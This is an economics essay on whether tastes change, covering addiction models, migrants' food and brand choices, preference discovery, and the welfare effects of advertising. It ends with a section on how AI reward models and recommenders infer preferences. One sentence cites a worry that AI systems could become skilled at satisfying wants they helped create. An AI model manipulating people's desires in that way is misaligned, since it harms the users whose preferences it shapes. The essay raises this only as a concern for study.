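Foresight is compatible with changing tastes. Suppose a man knows that smoking strengthens his taste for cigarettes. If he expects the price to double, he has good reason to smoke less now, so that he will want fewer cigarettes when they become expensive. He behaves exactly like Becker and Murphy's smoker, whose tastes are fixed but whose stock of past consumption grows. Dragone and Raggi, who defend the model, describe its habit-forming part as "the effect of past choices on current preferences". The birth records therefore count against the view that smokers ignore the future, but they don't show whether smoking changes a smoker's tastes or only adds to his stock.

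Becker and Murphy insisted that their theory differed from theories of changing preferences in more than language. In many of those theories, two personalities compete for control of one person, and the one who wants to quit joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. Becker and Murphy's addict has a single consistent plan and never needs such restraint.

Gruber and Koszegi showed that smokers can look ahead without sticking to a plan. Suppose a smoker counts everything in the future at half its value, however distant it is, and each cigarette gives him pleasure worth 10 when he smokes it and harm worth 15 later. Today he weighs 10 against 7.5, so he smokes. Next month's pleasure and harm are both in the future, so he weighs 5 against 7.5 and plans to quit then. When next month comes, he weighs 10 against 7.5 again and smokes. This smoker also responds to announced taxes, much as a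 smoker who sticks to his plans would, and Gruber and Koszegi couldn't tell the two models apart in their data.

In one study, smokers trying to cut down tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above their daily limit. Someone who can stick to a plan would have little reason to do this. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of those had quit by then. They may have failed to follow their plans, or they may have misjudged how hard it is to stop. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, tested for this kind of inconsistency with Russian data that follow the same people over time. They rejected it for both young and adult smokers, and found that the young discount the future much more heavily than adults do.

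If the inconsistency is real, it is unclear whether it counts as a change in taste. The smoker reverses his ranking of the same cigarette and the same harm as the date approaches, but he follows one fixed rule all his life.

### People who move

Someone who moves to another part of the country faces the same shops and prices as her new neighbours but has a different past. If her purchases differ from those of neighbours with similar incomes, prices can't be the reason. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, used this idea to study packaged groceries in the United States, where the leading brand often varies by region. They combined records of households' purchases with a survey asking members where they were born and where they had lived since.

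Bronnenberg and colleagues found that migrants' purchases moved about 60% of the way towards those of their new neighbours straight after the move. Half of the remaining gap was still there more than 20 years later. For example, if a coffee brand had 70% of the market where migrants grew up and 20% where they moved to, they would on average buy it about 40% of the time on arrival and still more than 30% of the time two decades later. The researchers could detect the influence of places that people had left 50 years earlier. They calculated that brand preferences account for 40% of the variation in market shares between regions.

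The comparison assumes that migrants would have bought the same things as the people who stayed behind if they hadn't left. A woman who leaves because she never fitted in might already have had unusual tastes in coffee. But that would tend to make migrants less like the people they left behind, so it can hardly explain why the resemblance lasts for decades.

The study is good evidence that past experience affects what people want to buy, but it is less clear what that experience changes in them. In a presentation of the study, Bronnenberg and colleagues listed habit in Becker and Murphy's sense, learning, advertising and the influence of other people as possible sources of brand preference. Consumption capital is an awkward explanation, because it is hard to think of a skill someone could gain from drinking one instant coffee for twenty years that would be useless with another. Trust is a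 more plausible explanation. A shopper may know that her old brand is reliable and not bother to find out whether the local one is as good. Her tastes could then be the same as her neighbours'.

In a 2016 article, David Atkin used household surveys to compare people who had moved between Indian states with their new neighbours. The migrants kept their food preferences, so a family from a rice-growing state might go on buying rice where wheat was cheaper. As a result, migrants got fewer calories per rupee spent on food. Atkin estimated that the worst-affected migrants would have consumed 7% more calories if they had shared their neighbours' preferences.

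Stigler and Becker have a better reply to Atkin than to the coffee drinkers, because cooking is a skill. A woman who has cooked rice all her life may well make a better dinner from a rupee's worth of rice than from a rupee's worth of wheat. Her skill would then make rice effectively cheaper for her, whatever the market prices. But a neighbour could have taught her to make the local bread. Many of these migrant families were short of food and had the most to gain from learning, so if skill were the whole explanation, they should have learned quickly.

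A researcher could test this by offering migrants and locals the same dishes, ready cooked, at the same prices. If a lack of cooking skill had kept the migrants from buying wheat, they should now choose wheat dishes as often as the locals do. If they still chose rice, cooking skill could not be the reason. A defender of stable tastes could then suggest that enjoying wheat is also a skill, but this would be much harder to test.

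### What people believe

Information is often easier to isolate than skill, because researchers can ask people what they believe and can change those beliefs. Becker and Murphy treated the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking as a natural experiment. They cited an estimate that 11 years later, consumption per head was down 34% for cigarettes and 45% for tar and nicotine. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 had fallen by more than a third, although most of the harm they were avoiding was decades away. Becker and Murphy concluded that most smokers were not short-sighted.

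But the report reached the whole country at once, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. Smoking may also have become less fashionable, or Americans may have come to care more about their health. An experiment can avoid this problem by informing only some people. Suppose researchers give a leaflet on heart disease to a randomly chosen half of a group of smokers. They then ask everyone how likely smoking is to damage the heart and how much they would pay for a packet of cigarettes. If the leaflet raises the estimated risk by 20 percentage points and lowers the price smokers would pay by 40p, each point lowers that price by 2p. Now suppose that over the next decade the estimated risk rises by 50 points across the country and the price smokers would pay falls by £1.50. The change in beliefs would account for £1 of that fall, leaving 50p to be explained by tastes, friends, habit or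 something else.

This calculation assumes that each one-point change in belief has the same effect on smoking, and that the leaflet works only by changing beliefs. But if the leaflet includes a photograph of a diseased heart, some smokers may start to find cigarettes disgusting without believing they are any more dangerous. To test for this, the researchers could give a third group the photograph without the facts. They would still need to ask about the right belief, because a smoker may have known about heart disease for years and learn from the leaflet that quitting at fifty still helps.

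Pascaline Dupas ran an experiment of this kind in Kenya, which she reported in 2011. In schools she selected at random, teenagers learned that older men were much more likely to have HIV than teenage boys. Pregnancies among the girls then fell by 28%, and the girls reported having fewer older partners and more partners their own age. The official curriculum, which urged abstinence, had no effect on pregnancies. The teenagers responded to a fact about risk but not to an appeal to live differently, much as one would expect if their tastes were stable. But the lesson may also have made relationships with older men seem shameful.

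Researchers can also compare people who already differ in what they know. Bronnenberg, Dubé, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2015 that American pharmacists bought national brands of headache pills 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. The store's own pills contain the same drug and cost less. Pharmacists seem unlikely to have unusual tastes in painkillers, so knowledge probably explains most of this difference. A lack of knowledge may also explain some of the brand loyalty of migrants, at least for products that differ only in name.

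### Finding out what one likes

A person can also be wrong about her own tastes. In *Preference Discovery* (2018), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig distinguished learning facts about a product from learning whether one likes it. One of them had never eaten celeriac and expected to dislike it, but she enjoyed it when she tried it and now buys more of it. In their account, she had the taste all along and discovered it by trying celeriac.

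The theory assumes that people are born with fixed tastes but learn what they like only by trying things. Suppose a shopper knows from experience that £1 of carrots gives her a satisfaction of 5. She thinks £1 of celeriac is equally likely to give her 2 or 6, so she expects 4 on average and would lose 1 in expected satisfaction by trying it. If celeriac turns out to be worth 6, she gains 1 each time she buys it afterwards. If it turns out to be worth 2, she goes back to carrots. Her expected gain is therefore 0.5 per later purchase, so trying celeriac is worthwhile if she expects to make more than two later purchases. People are less likely to experiment if they are impatient, poor or averse to risk, or if they would have to buy a lot of something to learn whether they like it.

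The process leaves people too pessimistic. If the shopper overrates turnips, she buys them, discovers her mistake and stops, but if she underrates celeriac badly enough, she never buys it and so never learns that she was wrong. Her choices eventually settle down, but that doesn't prove she knows what she likes, since she may just have stopped trying new things. This could also apply to Atkin's migrants. A poor family has little money to risk on unfamiliar food, so it could keep buying rice for years without finding out that it likes wheat better.

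Delaney and colleagues tested the theory in an online experiment with imaginary goods. Each good had a fixed money value for each participant, who saw only a rough guess at it until she bought at least one unit. As the theory predicts, participants changed their minds less often as the rounds went by, and some never tried goods that would have earned them more. They also made more mistakes than the theory allows for. Because the experimenters fixed the values, the results show how people search when tastes are stable, but not whether tastes are stable outside the experiment.

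Still, economists can test for discovery. If people are discovering fixed tastes, they should mostly change their choices just after trying something new, and less often as they gain experience. Discovery is therefore a poor explanation for the woman who went from 9 to 18 hours of music, because she had been going to concerts all year and should have known by then how much she liked them. Discovery would be a better explanation if the extra 9 hours were all opera and she had never heard an opera before.

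### Better tests on choices alone

The usual way to test for stable tastes is to look for choices that no single ranking could produce, as with the films and dinners, but this can miss real changes. Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, asked why Americans and Australians were eating less beef and more chicken. The meat industry blamed health worries and was spending money to win customers back. Chalfant and Alston found that prices and total spending on meat could explain the figures for both countries without any change in taste. Beef had become more expensive and chicken cheaper. The health explanation also fit poorly with pork consumption. People worried about red meat should have cut back on pork too, yet Australians were eating more of it and Americans about as much as before.

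But rising incomes make it hard to fail such a test. Suppose a shopper spends £50 on meat in one year and £100 the next, at similar prices. She could have afforded the first year's basket in the second year, but not the second year's basket in the first. Her purchases will then pass the test however much her tastes have changed. Chalfant and Alston's pork comparison is arguably stronger evidence than the formal test, because it looks for an effect that a change in taste should have had.

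People also contradict themselves through carelessness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, measured how closely shoppers' choices fit a single ranking. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and 0.95 means that some fixed ranking fits all of a person's choices if the economist ignores alternatives less than 5% cheaper than what the person bought. They scored 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China on two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The same people then made 22 decisions in an experiment, dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out.

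Customers who were consistent in the supermarket were no more likely than others to be consistent in the experiment. Consistency scores were only weakly to moderately related across kinds of food and across periods in the same supermarket. A low supermarket score may therefore reflect more than carelessness. Shoppers' tastes could have changed over the two years, though hardly during the experiment's 22 quick decisions. But Chen and colleagues also found that supermarket choices were more random, and that consistency there varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Their study measures how consistent people's choices are, and a shopper whose tastes changed once could score worse than one whose tastes never changed.

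To tell a change in taste from noise, an economist has to specify how much noise to expect. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines a famous puzzle. People choosing between a safe prize and a gamble tend to pick the safe prize, but when they put a price on the gamble, they often value it above the safe prize. Many psychologists have concluded from this that people have no stable preferences and make them up as they answer.

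Suppose 100 people all slightly prefer £40 to an even chance of £100. When they choose between the two, each takes the £40 nine times out of ten. Pricing a gamble is harder, so each values it below £40 only six times out of ten. About 90 people will seem to prefer the safe prize when they choose, but only about 60 when they price the gamble, although their tastes are the same. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of results stable tastes could produce, and found that between 80% and 90% of several hundred past experiments were consistent with stable tastes.

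They then used data in which the same people had both chosen and priced, and assumed that tastes and errors follow bell-shaped distributions. With this more powerful test, they rejected stable tastes in about 80% of 84 sets of results. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when pricing in the other half, which doesn't match the pattern psychologists had described. The rejections could also mean that the assumption about errors is wrong. The test compares two ways of asking a question, so it provides little evidence about whether tastes last for years.

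Over longer periods, it matters whether past choices cause later ones. People who went to a concert in March may be more likely to go in April just because they liked music all along. Economists often model this with tastes that vary over time for reasons unconnected with anyone's choices, so going in March reveals a taste without affecting it. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, extended such a model so that what people can infer from past behaviour alters their tastes, as when investors become bolder after seeing others buy risky shares. Pramanik proved that this feedback can produce patterns of choice that are impossible if tastes develop independently of what people do.

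The proof doesn't separate taste from skill, since a skill that grows with use also makes today's choices depend on yesterday's. An experimenter could look for a simpler kind of feedback by giving away tickets to a March concert by lottery. On average, the winners would start out liking music as much as the losers, so if they bought more tickets in April, going to the concert must have changed something in them. A follower of Stigler and Becker would say that the winners had become better listeners, and the experimenter could test whether they heard more in a piece of music than the losers.

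## Persuasion and the measurement of harm

An economist who only wants to forecast ticket sales can attribute a rise in concert-going to skill or to taste, whichever is easier to work with. The choice matters when judging whether the concert-goers are better off because, as Pollak insisted, explanations that predict the same purchases can lead to opposite conclusions. Economists have debated this mostly in the context of advertising.

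### Wants that producers create

Economists usually defend rising production by saying that it satisfies people's wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) objected that this defence fails if production also creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons came on their own, it would make sense to supply the goods he wants. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them to greater efforts, having fewer demons might help him more than having more goods.

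In Galbraith's account, people come to want what their neighbours have, and firms speed this up with advertising, whose central function is "to create desires". He thought such wants could not be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded that we can't assume people are better off when production is higher. For example, a woman who wants and gets 18 hours of music may be no more satisfied than when she wanted and got 9.

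Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that, apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn to want things by seeing others enjoy them. Nobody felt a need for novels before there were any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. If a want is unimportant because production gave rise to it, then literature, music and painting are unimportant too. Hayek asked whether it was also reprehensible for schools to deliberately give children a taste for literature.

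Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because rivals pull buyers in other directions and even someone who heard from only one producer would pay more attention to the example of other people. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, revives Galbraith's worry for AI systems, which could become very good at satisfying wants they helped create.

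Hayek's argument shows that a want can be learned and still be important, but it leaves open whether a person gains every time she learns a new one. Suppose a pupil who dislikes poetry comes to love it after a year of lessons. The afternoons he now spends reading poems are a waste of time by his earlier tastes and a pleasure by his later ones. Hayek judged such cases by the later tastes, as most teachers would. Someone who feels sorry for a teenager because an advert has made him want expensive trainers is judging by the earlier ones. The judgement depends on the welfare standard, meaning the tastes by which we judge a change good or bad for a person, and neither Galbraith nor Hayek explained how to choose one.

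### Knowledge, "real or fancied"

Stigler and Becker quoted Galbraith on the creation of desires and answered that it is "neither necessary nor useful" to suppose that advertising changes tastes. They started from the fact that a good is only useful to people who know what it does. Berries are not food to someone who can't tell whether they are poisonous, and nobody eats them to prevent scurvy without knowing that they contain vitamin C. Advertising provides knowledge of this kind, and so raises g, the amount of prestige that a household believes it gets from each unit of a product. With advertising A, a household that buys x units expects this much prestige:

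Z = g(A) × x

If the product's price is p, the shadow price of prestige is p/g. A campaign that raises g from 1 to 2 therefore halves the shadow price of prestige without changing the product's price, so people buy more prestige.

Stigler and Becker called this knowledge "real or fancied", since buyers may believe in it "correctly or incorrectly". They also doubted that anyone could separate informative from persuasive advertising by its content. An accurate offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for 10 cents would be highly persuasive. The boast that Napoleon would have beaten Wellington if he could have bought a certain machine gun is bizarre, but readers can learn from it that machine guns were not available in 1814.

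Stigler and Becker could predict sales without asking whether the belief was true, because people buy according to what they believe. But its truth matters for judging welfare, because a buyer who is right about g gets prestige at half the price, while one who is wrong pays for prestige they don't get.

### The same 18 hours, judged four ways

We can put numbers on this with the woman who buys music at £1 an hour. She initially buys 9 hours, which are worth 6√9, or £18, to her and cost £9, so she is £9 better off than she would be without music. An advertising campaign then doubles her listening to 18 hours, while the price stays at £1.

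Suppose the campaign taught her to hear twice as much in an hour, or told her truthfully about concerts that are twice as good. Her 18 hours are now worth 6√36, or £36, and cost £18, so she comes out £18 ahead, £9 more than before. Most of this gain comes from the 9 hours she would have bought anyway, which used to be worth £18 and are now worth £25.46. The extra 9 hours are worth £10.54 and cost £9, which adds the remaining £1.54.

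Now suppose the campaign made her care more about music. By her old taste, 18 hours are worth 6√18, or £25.46, so the extra 9 hours add only £7.46 and cost £9, a loss of £1.54. By her new taste, they add £10.54, a gain of £1.54 after the same cost.

Finally, suppose the campaign was false. She thinks the new concerts are twice as good as the old ones, but they are equally good. She still buys 18 hours, but the extra 9 are really worth £7.46, so she loses £1.54.

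| What the campaign changed | Standard | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Her skill, or the true quality of the concerts | Her one fixed taste | +£9.00 |
| Her taste | Earlier taste | −£1.54 |
| Her taste | Later taste | +£1.54 |
| Only her belief about quality | Her one fixed taste | −£1.54 |

These amounts grow quickly with the strength of the campaign. If a false campaign multiplies the benefit she believes she gets by m, she loses 9(√m − 1)² pounds. An exaggeration of 10% loses her about 2p. If she believes that the concerts are four times as good as they are, she buys 36 hours and loses £9, her entire previous gain from music. If the campaign instead multiplies how much she cares about music by m, the same formula gives both her loss measured by her earlier taste and her gain measured by her later one.

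An economist who assumes that tastes are fixed can use only the top and bottom rows of the table. These are enough to condemn fraud, because if he can find out how good the concerts are, he can compare what the woman got with what she thought she was getting and record a loss. He has more difficulty with a campaign that tells no lies and teaches nothing, such as a perfume advert that shows a horse on a beach and makes no claim about the perfume. If people buy more of the perfume with no false belief and no better sense of smell, he can use only the top row, and has to treat the perfume as if it had improved. In the music example, that would mean recording a gain of £9 for someone who, by her earlier taste, lost £1.54.

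It is hard to settle even whether a belief about prestige is true, because advertising can make it true. An expensive watch impresses people only if they have seen the adverts too. If the campaign convinces everyone, a buyer who expects the watch to impress his colleagues is right, and a fixed-taste model counts his prestige as a real gain. But in Stigler and Becker's own theory of fashion, distinction is scarce and one person's gain is largely another's loss. The colleagues with plain watches are worse off, so the campaign may have brought little net benefit to the office as a whole.

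### The heroin user who sees it coming

Stigler and Becker use the same reasoning to claim that a heroin user who foresees the consequences is better off than he would be if someone stopped him. Suppose a year of heroin gives a man euphoria worth £5,000 more than he pays for it, but the damage to his stock of euphoric capital will cost him £4,000 over the rest of his life. By his own tastes he gains £1,000 overall, which he would lose if someone stopped him.

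If he expected £4,000 of damage and the true figure is £7,000, he loses £2,000. In the model, this is a loss like the one from the false campaign. A law that stopped him might have made him better off, and so might an honest leaflet. Stigler and Becker's conclusion therefore doesn't support selling heroin by hiding its effects.

A harder case for the model is a man who correctly predicts how heroin will affect his euphoria but doesn't foresee that it will also make him indifferent to his children. He has lost little by the tastes he ends up with, but this may be the worst thing that ever happened to him by the tastes he began with. If he had foreseen the indifference, he could have weighed it by his old tastes before he started, and the conclusion might still hold. But the user in the 1977 paper foresees only a loss of capital, and a man who expects only to get less out of each dose has no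 reason to guard against ceasing to care about other things.

### Judging advertising by earlier and later tastes

Economists who accept that advertising changes tastes have to choose a welfare standard. In the survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, Bagwell (2003) credits the first welfare analysis of such advertising to Braithwaite, who in 1928 measured buyers' welfare by the tastes they had before they saw any advertising. On that standard, advertising by a monopolist harms consumers unless it also lowers the price enough. In the music example, the price would have to fall from £1 to about 83p to make up for the change in the woman's taste. Braithwaite thought advertising could lower the price, because a firm that sells more may be able to produce more cheaply.

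Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, tried both standards and added the firm's profit to the calculation. An example with a single firm shows how their argument works. Eighty people would each buy at most one brooch, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from nothing to £8. A brooch costs £2 to make. The firm earns the most by charging £5, selling 30 brooches for a profit of £90. A campaign then raises everyone's valuation by a quarter, so the highest is now £10. The firm now earns the most by charging £6, selling 32 brooches for a profit of £128 before the cost of the campaign.

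So the firm will pay up to £38 for the campaign. But £30 of this comes from the 30 people who would have bought a brooch anyway and now pay £1 more for it. Dixit and Norman treated this as a transfer from buyers to the firm, which leaves the two no richer overall. Only the two extra brooches add value. Judged by the earlier tastes, they are worth about £4.90 each, £2.90 more than they cost to make, so the campaign creates £5.80 of value. Judged by the later tastes, they are worth about £6.13 each, so it creates £8.25. If the campaign costs £20, the firm will run it, although buyers and the firm together lose by either standard.

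Dixit and Norman also showed that a monopolist always advertises too much if advertising raises its price. The firm keeps advertising until the last pound it spends brings in only one more pound, so a slightly smaller campaign would leave its profit about the same and let its existing customers pay less.

This result is surprising, since one might expect advertising to look good when judged by the tastes it created. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the result assumes the product was already going to the people who value it most by the later tastes. Suppose that Anna would pay £7 for a brooch and Ben £3. The firm charges £7 and sells only to Anna. A campaign leaves Anna's valuation unchanged but raises Ben's to £13, and the firm now earns most by charging £13 and selling only to Ben. By the later tastes, this is a gain of £6, because the brooch goes to someone who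 values it at £13 instead of £7. Dixit and Norman's method shows no gain, because the firm sells one brooch both before and after the campaign, and the £6 is counted as a transfer. The objection is strongest if Ben had never heard of the brooch. If he knew all about it and the campaign worked on his vanity, selling it to him instead of Anna would still be a loss of £4 by the earlier tastes.

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, questioned the standard itself. According to Bagwell, they thought advertising's direct effect on buyers should count, since people may enjoy the prestige it gives a product. In the brooch example, the 30 people who would have bought anyway now value their brooches at about £1.63 more each, or £48.75 in total. Dixit and Norman leave out this gain because they use the same tastes before and after the advertising. Adding the gain to the £8.25 gives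 £57.

| Standard | Most the campaign could cost and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | £5.80 |
| Later tastes | £8.25 |
| The firm's profit | £38.00 |
| Earlier satisfaction compared with later satisfaction | £57.00 |

By the last of these standards, the firm advertises too little. If the campaign cost £45, the firm would not run it, although buyers and firm together would gain £12. The sales figures are the same in every row. The difference between the last row and Dixit and Norman's is whether a person is better off when she comes to like her existing possessions more. She plainly is if the brooches have improved. If only her taste has changed, comparing her satisfaction before and after requires a common scale for the two tastes, which purchases cannot provide. Liu had to assume such a scale for people who choose their own worldviews.

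The result is also open to factual doubt, because Dixit and Norman assumed that advertising raises prices, and Bagwell finds the evidence for this mixed. But where several firms compete, some advertising only takes customers from rivals, and Dixit and Norman found that there could be too much advertising even if prices fell.

The choice of measure can greatly change the estimated harm. In *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1996) applied a measure that includes advertising's direct effect on utility to campaigns for meat in Australia. In a discussion of their paper, also called *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Goddard (1996) notes that Dixit and Norman's method would put consumers' losses at less than a tenth of the paper's estimate. Counting the direct effect, which favoured the advertiser in the brooch example, here turned a net benefit to society into a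 net loss.

### Advertisements as goods and bads

*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) includes the direct effect while keeping tastes fixed. It treats advertisements as things people consume and puts them in the utility function alongside the products. An advert and its product are complements, like films and popcorn, so more of one makes people want more of the other. An advert is a good if people would pay to see it, and a bad if they would have to be paid to watch it. Becker asked why, if adverts shift tastes, nobody says the same of horror films, which people pay to be frightened by.

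Becker and Murphy mention a psychological study in which people paid more attention to adverts for a car after buying it. One would expect this if the adverts and the car are complements, though the buyers may also have wanted reassurance that they had chosen well.

In Becker and Murphy's theory, an advert can make people miserable and still sell the product, just as divorce or unemployment lowers a person's utility and makes him drink more. They thought that most television and radio adverts lower the audience's utility, and that broadcasters put on programmes to compensate people for the adverts.

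A woman owns trainers that are worth £6 to her. A new pair costs £5 and would be worth £8 to her, only £2 more than her old pair, so she doesn't buy it. Then an advert makes the new pair seem glamorous and raises its worth to her to £12. It is now worth £6 more than the old pair, so she buys it. After paying £5, she has £7 of value, £1 more than before. A different advert might make her ashamed of her old trainers, reducing their worth to her to £1, and also make the new pair less appealing, reducing its worth to £7. The new pair is again worth £6 more than the old one, so she buys it, but after paying £5 she has only £2 of value, £4 less than before she saw the advert.

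Sales records would look the same after either advert, because she would buy the new trainers at any price below £6. The difference would show only in how she treats the adverts themselves. If she knew what they would do to her, she would pay up to £1 to see the glamorous one and up to £4 to avoid the cruel one. The 1977 model would treat both adverts as a rise in g. Becker and Murphy's model improves on this because it can count the cruel advert as a harm, even though the advert makes no false claims and the viewer's tastes never change in their model.

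Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, applied Becker and Murphy's own test and argued that most of what people think of as advertising must be a bad, since hardly anyone watches television for the adverts. Becker and Murphy had said much the same about television, so he was objecting less to their theory than to the idea that it vindicates advertisers. They could still reply that viewers accept the adverts in exchange for the programmes, and that if someone chooses to watch both, the package must be worth having, at least if she knows how the adverts will affect her. That reply fails for an advert on a passing bus because, as Bagwell points out, people can't avoid it and get nothing in return. The reply is also weak for the cruel trainers advert, since someone who tunes in for a football match is unlikely to expect an advert to make her ashamed of her shoes.

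Governments face this question when they consider restricting advertising. *The Effects of Banning Advertising on Demand, Supply and Welfare* (Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell, 2014) concluded that the welfare effect of a possible ban on junk-food advertising depends on whether we regard the adverts as something buyers value or as persuasion that leads them away from their underlying preferences. Data on what people buy with and without the adverts can show how much less junk food they would buy under a ban, but not which of these views is right.

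Becker and Murphy's theory doesn't account for every change in what people want. If a person has a fixed utility function over adverts and products, and knows what an advert will do to her, she should judge it the same way before and after seeing it. The pupil who came to love poetry might judge his lessons differently before and after, even if he knew what they would do. He would have paid to get out of them, and now he wouldn't give them up. A defender of fixed tastes could say that he had misjudged how much he would enjoy poetry, as one of Delaney and her colleagues misjudged celeriac. A teacher could check this by asking him beforehand. If he agreed that the lessons would make him love poetry, but still wanted to avoid them because he didn't want to become that sort of person, then the lessons didn't change his mind by correcting a mistaken belief.

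## Do AI preference learners assume fixed tastes?

A preference learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. When someone starts choosing differently, its designers, like economists, must decide what changed. They seldom discuss the problem in economists' terms, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) does. It names Stigler and Becker as the most influential of the economists who avoided modelling changes in preference. It also quotes a passage that distinguishes treating stable tastes as a fact from treating them as a convention. A learner's designers could hold tastes fixed for either reason, or simply because their data have no dates.

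Suppose a chatbot sometimes offers a woman two answers, one detailed and one short, and asks which she prefers. In January she picks the detailed answer 8 times out of 10, but in June only 2 times out of 10. She may have started a job that leaves her less time to read. She may have learned enough about her subject to do without explanations, or noticed that the long answers contain more mistakes. Or she may just have come to like short answers.

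These explanations fit the twenty choices equally well, but they lead to different forecasts. If the job is the reason, she will want detailed answers again on holiday. If she has learned the subject, she will want them when she takes up a new subject. If mistakes put her off detailed answers, she would want them again from a more accurate chatbot.

### One reward function for every month

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from a record of what someone did, such as the routes a driver took, and work backwards to a reward function that would make this behaviour sensible. People don't always pick the option with the highest score, so researchers usually allow for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common rule, known as Boltzmann rationality:

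probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × its expected utility)

If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best option.

Chatbot developers more often start from comparisons between pairs of answers. They use these to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

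P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.39 for A gives 80%.

The woman's January choices imply that detailed answers score 1.39 higher than the other kind, and her June choices imply that they score 1.39 lower. A static model pools the months, finds that she picked detailed answers 10 times out of 20, and gives both kinds the same score. It therefore treats her as indifferent, though she wasn't indifferent in either month. If she had been choosing at random, results this lopsided in these two directions would come up about three times in a thousand. The dates of her choices suggest that her taste changed, but the formula doesn't include dates. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that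 such a model treats changes over time as errors in the data.

The pooled score also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the month or the identity of the person choosing. They proved that when context is hidden, standard preference learning ranks options by how often they win comparisons, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose a man prefers short answers about medicine by 1 point for eleven months of the year, and detailed ones by 50 points in the twelfth, when he is ill. If he makes one comparison a month, short answers win 11 out of 12 and rank higher, although detailed answers are worth 3.25 points more to him on average.

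Pooling people has the same effect as pooling months. If ten readers who liked detail had answered in January and ten who liked brevity in June, the model would have produced the same tie. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that most chatbot training still uses one shared reward model, which averages over conflicting preferences and favours the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers could tell from a wide range that the model is missing relevant information, but not whether that information is the month, the reader or her job.

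Designers can also attribute the change to the woman's situation instead of her tastes. If the learner's input includes whether she has a job, one fixed reward function can score detailed answers higher when she is free and short ones higher when she is busy. Jacobs used the same approach to keep the ranking of ice cream and winter boots constant all year, and it carries the same risk here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The buyer may prefer apples, but without restrictions, a utility function could also assign a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. That function would fit the purchases perfectly but wouldn't predict any others.

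### Recommenders that follow their users

Recommenders choose which songs, posts or products a person sees online. Most use her past behaviour to predict what she will click on, play or buy. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that platforms have largely dropped systems that use people's ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. Many recommenders also assume that people with similar histories like similar things.

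A simple recommender might predict the woman's next choice from her last ten. Its predicted chance that she picks a detailed answer would fall from 80% at the end of January to 20% at the end of June, so it would track her choices far better than the pooled reward model. The recommender applies the same rule throughout, so its predictions change only because her history does.

This is closer to Becker's extended utility function of 1996 than to the 1977 paper. But Becker had to describe how each stock of experience builds up, whereas a recommender's designers can keep any pattern that predicts clicks. If the woman's flatmate had started using her account in June, her profile would have changed in the same way, and the recommendations would have suited whoever was using the account.

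### Explaining choices by false beliefs and temptation

An older preference learner comes much closer to Stigler and Becker's method. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) simulated people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. Each diner had a fixed utility for each restaurant. In the learner's model, a diner's odd behavior could result from a false belief or temptation, as well as from noise.

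The model represented temptation by dividing the value of anything d steps in the future by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, and a diner values a doughnut at 6 and a vegetarian meal at 10. When she sets off, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the vegetarian café six, so the doughnut counts for 1.2 and the meal for about 1.43, and she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal, still two steps away, for about 3.3, so she goes in. A diner who foresees this may take a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

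In one test, a diner ended up at a doughnut shop twice and reached a café once, by the longer route. A learner that ignored temptation would infer that she prefers doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. When the researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The test shows that people find this explanation plausible but does little to show that it is right.

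The learner handles false beliefs in a similar way. If a diner walks towards a closed noodle shop and then eats at the café, she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The learner assigns a probability to this explanation and to each of the others.

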